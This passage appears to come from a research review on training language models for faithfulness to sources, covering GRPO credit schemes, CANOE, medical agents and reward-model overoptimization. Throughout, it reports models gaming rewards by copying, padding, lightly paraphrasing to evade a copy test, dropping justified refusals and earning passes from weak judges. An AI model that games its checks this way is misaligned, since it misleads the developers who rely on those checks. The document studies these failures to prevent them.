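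GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Suppose the model writes two answers of three sentences each. The checker accepts all three sentences of the first answer, but one of them is copied. The second answer has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence. The rewards are 1 and 2/3, so every token of the first answer gets an advantage of +1 and every token of the second gets −1. Training then makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two supported sentences less likely.

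Pham and colleagues checked how often this happens in sampled answers. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 72% of the copied ones, 76% of the supported and informative ones the model wrote itself, and 59% of the empty ones.

Their alternative, authored-sentence credit, gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Fewer than half of its words are copied.
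2. The checker doesn't accept it from the question alone.
3. The checker accepts it from the passages.

A sentence that fails any test gets 0. For one that passes, the credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

The credit rises with the checker's confidence, from 0.26 at p = 0.6 to 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. Each sentence's advantage is its credit minus the average credit of all sentences sampled for that question, divided by the standard deviation of those credits.

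In the example with two answers, suppose the checker gives the four good written sentences its maximum support score, and none of them is empty. Each gets a credit of 1, while the copied sentence and the unsupported one get 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each good sentence gets a normalized credit of +0.71, whichever answer it is in, and the other two get −1.41.

Pham and colleagues prove that a sentence which fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earned credit. The proof covers only failures that the tests detect. It doesn't limit how many sentences an answer contains or require them to address the question.

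### Results of the repair

They trained two Qwen models and two Llama models and tested each on five question sets, three of which were not used in training. All the GRPO methods in this comparison used the same KL penalty. One of them, the "sentence reward", also scored each sentence separately but did not test for copying or emptiness.

The error rate is the share of generated sentences that Gemma-4-31B judged unsupported. A smaller MiniCheck model counted the supported sentences. Neither checker was used in training. The table shows results for two of the four models, averaged over the five question sets.

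| Model and reward | Written sentences unsupported | Supported written sentences per answer | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28% | 97 | 5% |
| KL penalty only | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27% | 83 | 23% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6% | 29 | 80% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 31% | 92 | 12% |
| Authored-sentence credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22% | 109 | 0.2% |
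| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38% | 50 | 5% |
| KL penalty only | 12.5% | 1.10 | 41% | 49 | 4% |
| Copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.41 | 16% | 40 | 7% |
| Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.04 | 43% | 50 | 4% |
| Authored-sentence credit | 10.9% | 1.57 | 25% | 55 | 0.7% |

Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, authored-sentence credit cut the error rate by a median of 38%, compared with 31% to 36% for the other methods. It was much better than the others at keeping content, and it raised the number of supported written sentences in every combination, by a median of 46%. Models trained with it also copied less than the untrained model in every combination, and the share of empty sentences fell.

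LongReward lowered the share of unsupported claims without clearly lowering their number. Here, the number of unsupported sentences per answer that the models wrote rather than copied fell in 16 of the 20 combinations, even though the models wrote more. The share of all sentences in the answer, written or copied, that were unsupported fell in 18 combinations.

The 46% figure overstates how much readers gained. It counts only sentences the model wrote rather than copied, so rewording a copied sentence raises it without adding information. Qwen3.5-9B's count of supported written sentences grew by 40%, but its answers grew by only 12%. On the question sets with reference answers, the models covered 45.0% of the key points before training and 46.8% after.

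Comparisons of whole answers support this more modest reading. Two judge models preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained models' in 51% and 49% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Human annotators, who didn't know which model had written each answer, preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trained model had a clearer advantage over the KL-penalised version, at 28 to 14. Both judge models rated the KL and copy-penalty versions below the untrained models.

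The annotators also checked single sentences from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 ELI5 questions, with one written sentence chosen at random from each version. They found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a relative cut of 25%. Gemma-4-31B, judging the same model on the same question set, found a drop from 27.9% to 17.4%, a relative cut of 38%. With a sample of this size, the difference between the two cuts may be due to chance, but the human figure is the better guide. Since the annotators also found fewer unsupported sentences after training, the improvement wasn't limited to automatic judges' ratings.

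### Which parts of the method matter

Removing the copy test from Qwen3.5-9B's training raised the share of copied words from 22% to 33%, above the untrained model's 28%. Removing the emptiness test raised the share of empty sentences from 13% to 19% and the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, from 3.7% to 7.5%.

When all of an answer's sentences shared one advantage, as in ordinary GRPO, the model wrote more supported sentences but also made more errors on four of the five question sets. This suggests that comparing sentences directly does more to improve accuracy than to increase the number of supported sentences.

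The evidence that graded credit helps is weaker. Replacing it with a plain 0 or 1 raised the error rate on all five question sets, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 points, while two training runs of the full method differed by up to 1.1 points on a single set.

### Paraphrase, padding and missing refusals

The copy test compares strings of words, so replacing a few words can defeat it. Suppose the bridge report contains the sentence "The inspectors found four small cracks in the north pier during their March visit." If a model writes "tiny" for "small" and "support" for "pier", no run of five words matches, and the measured share of copied words falls from 100% to zero. The sentence would then earn full credit if the checker gave it the highest possible support score.

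Pham and colleagues looked for this exploit and found little sign of it. Sentences just below the copying threshold fell from 11.3% of the models' written sentences before training to 9.2% after. Very close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. But the typical written sentence was as close to its nearest source sentence as before.

In one of their published examples, the trained model barely reworded its source. The passage describes Linux as "very much like UNIX" and as having become very popular "over the last several years". The model called it "very similar to UNIX" and said that it had gained popularity "over the last several years". A light paraphrase like this does little harm to readers, but it is weak evidence that the model can write reliably on its own. Training lasted only one pass through the questions, and a model trained for longer might exploit the loophole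 more.

Irrelevant detail may be a more serious gap. The second test removes statements that follow from the question, but a fact that nobody asked for, such as the bridge report's page count, passes all three tests. In another published example, the trained model was asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. It explained the tax rules correctly, then added that winners can take a jackpot as a single payment or over 30 years. Meta's researchers had used a separate relevance judge to limit such padding, but authored-sentence credit doesn't include one. Padding could also explain why the judges didn't prefer answers with more supported sentences.

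The method also discourages correct refusals. The models were told to say so if the passages didn't contain the answer, and the judge model found the answer in the passages for only about a quarter of the ELI5 questions. The trained Qwen3.5-9B declined 0.3% of the questions, down from 4.3% before training. When a trained model answered a question that the untrained model had rightly declined, the judge usually preferred the refusal, and the new answer's win rate was 32%. Pham and colleagues suggest combining their method with a reward for justified refusals.

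Empty assertions like those Ramprasad and Wallace tested may also raise the score from the reward's checker. In one of their examples, adding a claim that the summary agreed with the document raised AlignScore's score for a statement about a PlayStation release date from 0.33 to 0.76. If a model learned to put such a claim inside the sentence itself, and the reward's checker reacted in the same way, the credit would rise from 0 to 0.60.

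Pham and colleagues trained each competing method only once per model, and no model had more than 9 billion parameters. Larger models may find other exploits, or may need fewer shortcuts because they write more reliable sentences from the start.

### Copied text can still mislead

Copying matters partly because copied answers don't serve readers well. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people rate answers from four search products that cite web pages. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations, with 89.5% fully supporting the sentence they accompanied, but the lowest usefulness rating. YouChat had the least accurate citations, at 63.6%, and the highest usefulness rating. Across the four products, the correlation between citation accuracy and usefulness was −0.96.

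Among the four products, those whose sentences were closer to the cited pages also tended to have more accurate citations. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, and their usefulness ratings ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 on a five-point scale. When someone asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. These statements didn't answer the question, but the citations supported them, so a support score can't detect this kind of copying from the wrong part of a source.

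Copied text can even misrepresent its source. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 news summaries made entirely of extracts from the articles, and 30% had at least one of five kinds of problem. One article reported that more than 200 climbers had died trying to climb Mount Everest, and that an expedition planned to remove rubbish from the mountain. A summary joined fragments of the two statements, so that the climbers seemed to have died "to clean up the trash".

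Most of the problems were less severe. The most common, found in 15% of the summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" that didn't clearly refer to anything. Only about 4% contained a word that referred to the wrong thing, and about 1% joined statements in a way that implied something false. The summaries came from older systems that selected text without rewriting it, and a current language model could repair many of these problems.

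A checker that reads one sentence at a time is poorly suited to finding such errors. Suppose a bridge report includes the sentence "It should close immediately" about a footpath. A model could copy that sentence directly after one about the bridge, so that "It" appears to mean the bridge, even though both sentences are in the report. Four of the five automatic measures that Zhang, Wan and Bansal tested had little or no correlation with the human labels.

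### The case for copying

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that models should copy more. They start from the same evidence as Pham and colleagues. In RAGTruth's answers, the models that copied more also hallucinated less. Long and colleagues also argue that in fields such as medicine, quoting exactly avoids paraphrasing errors and lets readers find the evidence.

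They prompted models to write heavily copied answers and filtered the results for support, relevance and fluency. They then used DPO to train models to prefer these answers to ordinary ones. The training pairs came from only 365 questions.

Their main test, FaithEval, uses passages that contradict common knowledge and counts answers that follow the passage as correct. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way answered 92.6% correctly, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative they tested on that model. On questions with ordinary passages, average accuracy across three models also rose from 90.3% to 95.7%.

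Copying may not explain all of the improvement. When Long and colleagues knew the correct answer to a training question, they added it to the best copied response and added wrong answers to the other copied responses. Those pairs taught the model which conclusion to draw as well as how to word it. The accuracy tests also had definite correct answers, so they provide little evidence about whether a longer explanation made of quotations would satisfy a reader.

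How much fluency the answers lost depended on how strictly the model had to copy. With Mistral-7B, answers made only of rearranged source sentences were much less fluent by an automatic measure. Letting the model revise a draft until it copied enough produced answers about as fluent as ordinary ones. *BLooP* (2026), which steers a model toward word pairs from the source as it writes a summary, also improves faithfulness with some extra copying. Its human raters saw no loss of readability.

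Whether copying counts as an exploit therefore depends on the task. Someone who asks for the exact wording of a contract's termination clause needs a quotation, but someone who asks how two clauses interact probably needs new sentences. Long and colleagues also warn that a model trained to copy will repeat its source's errors and biases, as usually happens when faithfulness is put ahead of factuality.

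Results from Pham and colleagues suggest that plain faithfulness rewards are not enough to produce useful quotations. They agree that some applications call for verbatim quotation, and say that these rewards already produce it. But the quotations from plain GRPO averaged 14 words and contained far fewer of the correct answers than the untrained model's text. Long and colleagues selected copied answers for relevance as well as support, and a developer who wants useful quotations would probably have to do the same.

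## What happens to faithfulness when the reward contains no faithfulness score

Models learned to copy, pad and refuse when their reward included a faithfulness score. A developer could instead reward only correct final answers, which a simple rule can check against a reference. In several experiments, though, this made models less faithful to their documents, so a flawed scorer may still be better than none. One method, CANOE, raised faithfulness without a trained scorer, perhaps partly because the model couldn't answer many of the questions from memory.

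### Correct medical answers with unsupported reasons

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical exam questions by searching clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of drugs and diseases. Before answering, the model writes a summary of the evidence, in which each claim should cite a numbered search result.

Chen, Zhang and Cai first trained the model on 38,000 worked examples with correct answers and supported claims. They then trained it with GRPO on other questions, rewarding either correct answers alone or correct answers with support for each claim.

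| Version | Correct answers | Unsupported claims | Match with physicians' claims | Overall quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 | 3.42 |
| Correct-answer reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 | 3.65 |
| Reward that requires support | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 | 4.38 |

The correct-answer reward raised accuracy by five points and nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. A claim counts as unsupported if it has no citation or if none of the results it cites supports it. Since this reward gives no credit for citations, the model may have left some out for claims it could have supported. But the evidence summaries also included fewer of the claims physicians thought they should contain, which missing citations wouldn't explain.

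In one published example, a man with diabetes and a past heart attack needs his first diabetes prescription. After a single search, the model rewarded for correct answers recommends the right drugs. It then adds from memory, without a citation, that one of them cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% applied only to cardiovascular deaths. The recommendation earns full reward, but a doctor who relied on the explanation would overestimate the drug's benefit.

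The overall quality score averages five grades, so its 0.23-point rise hid declines in two of them. The correct-answer reward raised the grades for correctness, relevance and consistency by 0.30 to 0.78 points, but lowered the grade for factual support by 0.43 and the grade for avoiding overclaiming by 0.10.

A small entailment classifier supplied the support reward and GPT-5.5 judged the claims, so the judge was independent of training. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost the same rates, and two physicians agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91% of a sample of 300 cited claims.

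Chen and colleagues also replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions. The model rewarded for correct answers still got 69% of questions right, a drop of about 5 points. The model trained only on examples dropped about 8 points, and the model trained to support its claims dropped about 17. These drops are approximate because the accuracies with normal search results seem to come from the full tests, while those with unrelated results come from a sample of 800 questions. They still suggest that the reward for correct answers made the model rely more on memory.

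The more successful reward gives credit for a correct answer only if the classifier finds every claim in the summary supported by its own citations, with a probability above 0.7. It also includes a graded support score and smaller terms that favour relevant searches and discourage needless ones. Without the all-or-nothing condition, the graded score still lowered unsupported claims, but only to 12.8%.

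Training did not make the model's summaries vaguer, as measured by a count of medical terms, and it brought their wording only slightly closer to that of their sources. But when the team doubled the weight on the graded score, the model began to hedge and its accuracy fell by a point. In simulated patient consultations, the correct-answer reward raised the safety score only from 50.5 to 51.3, while the reward that required support raised it to 64.5.

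A 14-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. Its unsupported claims rose from 15.2% to 30.5% under the correct-answer reward and fell to 4.3% when the reward required support.

### Unfaithful steps that lead to correct answers

The evidence from other studies is weaker. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, trained three Qwen3 models on questions about supplied passages. One reward measured only how many words the final answer shared with the reference answer. The other added the share of reasoning steps that a small trained checker found faithful to the passages.

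Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, judged the steps afterwards. Each cell in the table shows Qwen's score first and Gemma's second.

| Model size | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

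Under the answer reward, the smallest model became three to four points less faithful, the largest lost one or two points, and the middle one became slightly more faithful. Adding the step reward gave the highest faithfulness at every size and also improved the answers.

The answer reward used neither judge, so the drop for the smallest model isn't a result of training against them. The judges were less independent of the step reward, because Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma 4 model had helped label the examples used to train the step reward's checker. The improvement from that reward may therefore come partly from models learning the judges' preferences.

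A correct answer doesn't reliably indicate that the reasoning behind it was faithful. In Pham and colleagues' human-annotated test set, half of the reasoning chains with an unfaithful step still ended in the right answer. The set contains only chains on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the proportion may differ in ordinary use. In one chain, a model had to name the main airport of the city where a footballer's club was based. It used the fact that the club's district, Bromma, is in Stockholm, which is true but not in the passages it was given. Its correct answer would still have earned full reward.

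*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, whose step-by-step reward the previous section described, also tested a reward based only on whether the answer was correct. The table shows the share of final answers that Qwen3-32B judged faithful, averaged over five question sets. Neither reward used Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | Correct-answer reward | Correct-answer and step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
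| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

Rewarding correct answers made the DeepSeek model's answers much more faithful and the larger Qwen model's much less faithful. However, the share of the DeepSeek model's reasoning chains in which every sentence was faithful fell during training.

That measure depends on length because a longer chain has more chances to include an unfaithful sentence. Qwen3-1.7B produced about eight times as many tokens after training on correct answers as it did after training with the step reward. If the DeepSeek model's chains also grew, length could explain part of the decline.

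A reward for correct answers contains some information about faithfulness. Before training, 21% of the sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning were unfaithful when its answer was right, compared with 41% when it was wrong. Rewarding right answers should therefore favour more faithful reasoning on average, but it also reinforces every unfaithful sentence in reasoning that leads to a right answer.

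To see whether those sentences matter, the researchers had GPT-5.2 use them to write new questions that would expose unfaithful reasoning. The untrained DeepSeek model answered 41% of these questions faithfully, but this rate is artificially low because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidates each time. Correct-answer training raised the rate to 53%, and the step reward raised it to 66%.

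### CANOE's rule-checked answers

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, created CANOE to improve faithfulness with rules instead of a trained scorer. They started with facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as that Super Mario's country of origin is Japan. GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question around each fact, so the correct answer was known in advance. The 10,000 training examples were of four kinds:

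- The passage states the answer directly.
- The model has to combine up to four linked facts to find the answer.
- The prompt mixes several passages in random order, and the model has to find the relevant ones.
- The passage contains an altered fact, for example that Super Mario comes from France, and the model has to give the altered answer.

The model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, and finally a short answer of a few words. It can earn one point from each of three rewards:

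1. The short answer exactly matches the known answer.
2. A language model that sees the long answer instead of the passage can still give the correct short answer.
3. The output has the required format.

The second reward extends the method to longer text. "Super Mario originated from Japan" earns the point because a reader could answer the question from that sentence alone. But the rule checks only the fact the question asks for, so a long answer that also included an invented release date would still earn full marks.

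Si and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets. The first five rows of the table show accuracy on short answers, and the last three show the share of outputs in which MiniCheck found no unsupported statement. MiniCheck was not part of the reward.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, altered facts | 58.2% → 80.9% | 61.0% → 75.2% |
| CNQ, altered facts | 45.2% → 73.4% | 68.2% → 76.4% |
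| FaithEval, altered facts | 52.0% → 74.6% | 56.1% → 70.5% |
| FiQA, true facts | 59.3% → 84.9% | 68.4% → 83.5% |
| Four sets with retrieved passages | 44.8% → 51.7% | 45.3% → 50.2% |
| News summaries | 64.2% → 74.4% | 63.4% → 72.4% |
| Text simplification | 77.1% → 84.4% | 57.8% → 86.1% |
| Long answers to questions | 58.5% → 64.9% | 61.2% → 65.2% |

Llama's average rose from 57.4% to 73.6%, above GPT-4o's 65.3%. The paper reports a larger main gain, 22.6 points, because it counts a short answer as correct only if the answer matches the reference exactly. Untrained Llama often gave the right answer in a longer sentence. On FiQA, 59% of its answers contained the right one, but only 11% matched it exactly.

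The gains on short answers were largest on the tests that resembled the training data. Three of the tests use altered facts, and the training examples use the same list of relations between facts as ConFiQA. The gains were only five to seven points on the test sets with retrieved passages, which are closer to ordinary use.

MiniCheck accepts copied sentences more readily than reworded ones, so copying may account for some of the gain on long outputs. But the quality grades GPT-4o gave those outputs also rose, from 64 to 80 for Llama, so the model wasn't just producing fragments of its sources.

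When the reward covered only short answers, the model copied fragments of the passage even if asked for a summary or a full explanation, and its quality grade for long outputs fell to 23.5. Replacing the trained scorer with a rule therefore did not prevent exploitation.

The training examples alone don't explain CANOE's success either. When Si and colleagues trained Llama on the same examples in the ordinary way, without rewards, it averaged 56.4%, slightly lower than before training.

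### Whether the answer has to come from the document

These results might fit together if a correct-answer reward teaches faithfulness only when the model can't get the answer without the document. Let m be the chance that the model answers correctly from memory, and d the chance that it does so by reading. Reading then raises the expected reward by:

d − m

Suppose a model answers a medical question correctly with probability m = 0.8 from memory and d = 0.9 when it reads the document. Reading then raises the chance of a correct answer by only 0.1. If every answer in a GRPO group is correct, the advantages are all zero, so training doesn't favor answers based on reading over answers from memory. If the fact in the document has been altered so that the remembered answer is wrong, m is close to zero and reading adds about 0.9.

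The medical experiment fits this explanation. After the first training stage, the model still answered 58% of questions correctly when its search results were blank, compared with 70% normally. Training on correct answers could therefore improve accuracy by strengthening the model's recall.

CANOE allows a more direct test because Si and colleagues retrained Llama several times, replacing one kind of example each time. They replaced altered facts with true ones, and linked-fact and mixed-passage examples with simple ones.

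| Training examples | Accuracy on short answers | Long outputs with no unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.9% | 66.6% |
| All four kinds | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| Without linked facts | 69.4% | 71.7% |
| Without mixed passages | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Without altered facts | 67.8% | 69.7% |

Replacing the altered facts with true ones reduced the gains the most, as the explanation predicts. It removed 4.9 of the 8.0 points gained on long outputs, but only 5.3 of the 21.2 points gained on short answers. A model can therefore learn a good deal of faithfulness from true facts, at least when it has to search several passages or connect several facts to find them. The DeepSeek model's improved answers also suggest this, since its training questions came from ordinary datasets.

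So altered facts help, but "only" is too strong. The three losses on long outputs also add up to 12.2 points, more than the whole gain, so the effects of the different kinds of examples overlap, and the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each kind.

The reward also has to depend on the text that developers want to be faithful. In Chen and colleagues' medical experiment, the correct-answer reward did not depend on the evidence summary, so the model could write anything there without losing reward. CANOE's second reward requires the long answer to contain the requested fact. This might explain why CANOE's long outputs improved even though no checker scored them sentence by sentence, but the reward doesn't check the answer's other claims.

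Training on altered facts teaches a model to follow a document even when it is wrong, as faithfulness requires. This training didn't reduce what the models knew. When Si and colleagues removed the passages from FaithEval and asked for the true answers, the models did about as well as they had before training.

### The same question with and without the evidence

The passages in CANOE's examples contain the answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when it is missing. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that gives the model each question twice, once with a document that contains the necessary evidence and once with a nearly identical document that lacks the key information. A faithful model answers in the first case and declines in the second.

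Most of the 39 models tested were too willing to answer. The table shows a few of the results, averaged over four sets of questions. Users can turn written reasoning on or off in some of the Qwen models.

| Model | Answers without the evidence | Declines despite the evidence | Makes the right choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 28% | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 57% | 2% | 42% |
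| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 32% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17% | 9% | 75% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12% | 48% | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 Qwen models with reasoning on and off, and 10 of them answered without evidence more often with reasoning on. Developers often train reasoning by rewarding correct answers, which could contribute to this increase. But the two modes also differ in other ways, and Qwen3.5-9B answered without evidence less often with reasoning on.

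Some of the answers given without evidence were correct, so the model must have recalled or guessed them. A reward for correct answers would give these full marks, even though the model had ignored an instruction to use only the document. *RAGferee* found that some general reward models also favour answers without evidence.

Memory may also interfere when the evidence is present. On pairs with true facts, Gemma-4-31B correctly chose whether to answer or decline 76% of the time, and both the choice and the answer were right 71% of the time. On pairs with altered facts, these figures were 70% and 35%. The model usually answered when the document contained an answer, but often gave a different answer from the document's.

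Training can also use paired documents. Each pair shares one question, so the model has to use the document to decide whether to answer. TruthRL's reward, by contrast, gave every refusal the same value, whatever the documents contained.

Zhang and colleagues found that the source of the examples matters when training models with GRPO. If answerable questions come from one dataset and unanswerable ones from another, the model can learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking for evidence. For instance, a model that saw answerable questions only about bridges and unanswerable ones only about contracts might learn to decline every question about a contract.

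Adding more answerable questions improved the models' answers but made them answer more often without evidence, while adding more unanswerable ones reduced hallucination but led to needless refusals. This method avoids the need for a faithfulness scorer, but the developer still has to choose the mix of questions, which determines how cautious the model will be.

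## Whether better scorers prevent exploitation

Many of the models that learned to copy, pad or refuse were trained against small checkers or narrow rewards. Experiments with other kinds of scorer suggest that a better scorer would only partly solve the problem. A more accurate scorer lets training go further before quality falls. But accuracy doesn't help when the scorer's criteria leave out something that readers want, and some policies have learned to fool even strong judges.

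### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before further optimisation stops helping. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the scores its answers received from the gold model.

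The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. The shape of the curve depended on the method. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, with no training. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in the gold score, R, is then:

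best-of-n: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly exploitation reduces it. This β is not the penalty weight in earlier formulas. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β · d. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.4 when d = 2.7 and falls to zero at d = 7.4.

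Larger reward models had a lower β, while α stayed about the same under reinforcement learning. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the gain at the peak to 1.8. By this formula, a better scorer raises the peak and delays the fall, but quality still falls eventually unless β is zero.

More training data for the reward model also helped, once it had more than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from training against the reward model but didn't exploit it more. The KL penalty worked like stopping early, since the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was about the same with or without it.

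The same curve fits DPO and similar methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the fall in quality and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to measure how much extra data helps. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each could reach. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that trend continued, matching the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would require a total of about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well and implies a total of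 150 million.

They also proved a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further from its starting point can't raise the limit. The experiments only selected or reweighted sampled answers, so it isn't yet known whether the rule holds when a policy is learning.

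These reward models predicted general preferences, so a faithfulness scorer that reads the source may have a different curve. In Roit and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the version with the weaker penalty still did better on every human measure, but training may have ended before the curve peaked.

### Rare answers with very high scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the scorer's reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the scorer's error. In this model, a KL penalty can also fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

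Suppose a scorer scores ordinary answers at about 0 but mistakenly scores one answer in a million at 1,000. If training raises the frequency of that answer to one in 100, the average reward rises by 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, because the other 99% of answers are the same as before. If the scorer also scores one answer in a billion at 100,000, raising its frequency to one in 10,000 also adds 10, with a divergence of only about 0.001.

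If a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, there are always rarer and larger ones to exploit. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach any average reward while its KL divergence from the starting model stays arbitrarily close to zero, even if its answers are no better than the starting model's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true value, the KL penalty works, and true value keeps rising as the developer weakens the penalty.

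Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, whose scores appeared to have light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens with extreme scores and found none worth exploiting. But a scorer's errors are probably not independent of quality, which they think could explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

Most faithfulness rewards avoid the heavy-tail problem because they have a maximum, such as 1 for precision or a yes-or-no verdict. But a KL penalty can still be too weak to prevent exploitation. Suppose the starting model uses an exploit in 1% of its answers, and the exploit adds 0.3 to the reward. With a penalty weight of 0.04, GRPO's default, the policy that maximises the penalised objective uses the exploit in 95% of answers. In the retrieval experiments by Pham and colleagues, the same weight stopped copying from rising, but refusals still more than doubled.

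### Wrong verdicts and incomplete criteria

A scorer can fail because it misjudges answers or because it judges them by the wrong criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two causes in a study at the company Scale AI. They used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is:

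reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in the training reward, graded the answers with the same rubrics.

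The table's second column gives the share of all criteria that, before training, the judge passed and most of the panel rejected. The third column covers criteria that the judge had started to pass within the last 25 training steps, and gives the share that all three panel members rejected. The last column gives the change in overall quality, on a seven-point scale, when judges compared answers without the rubric.

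| Field and training judge | Wrongly passed before training | New passes that the panel rejected | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 39% → 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 63% → 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

With the weaker judge, about two thirds of the new passes in medicine were wrong by the end of training. That rate covers only recent changes, including criteria that flip back and forth between checkpoints, so it isn't the share of the total reward that was undeserved. The loss of quality also appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where the score of the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by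 step 450. With the stronger judge, the score kept rising to the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge in medicine about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did.

The judges made three main kinds of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge passed an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. For the bridge report, it might pass an answer that gives only the position of the cracks when the criterion asks for their position and size. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Claim splitting should reduce the first kind, since each part is checked separately.

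The weaker judge's score kept rising until the last steps or close to them, so it gave no warning. Asking three frontier models to grade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

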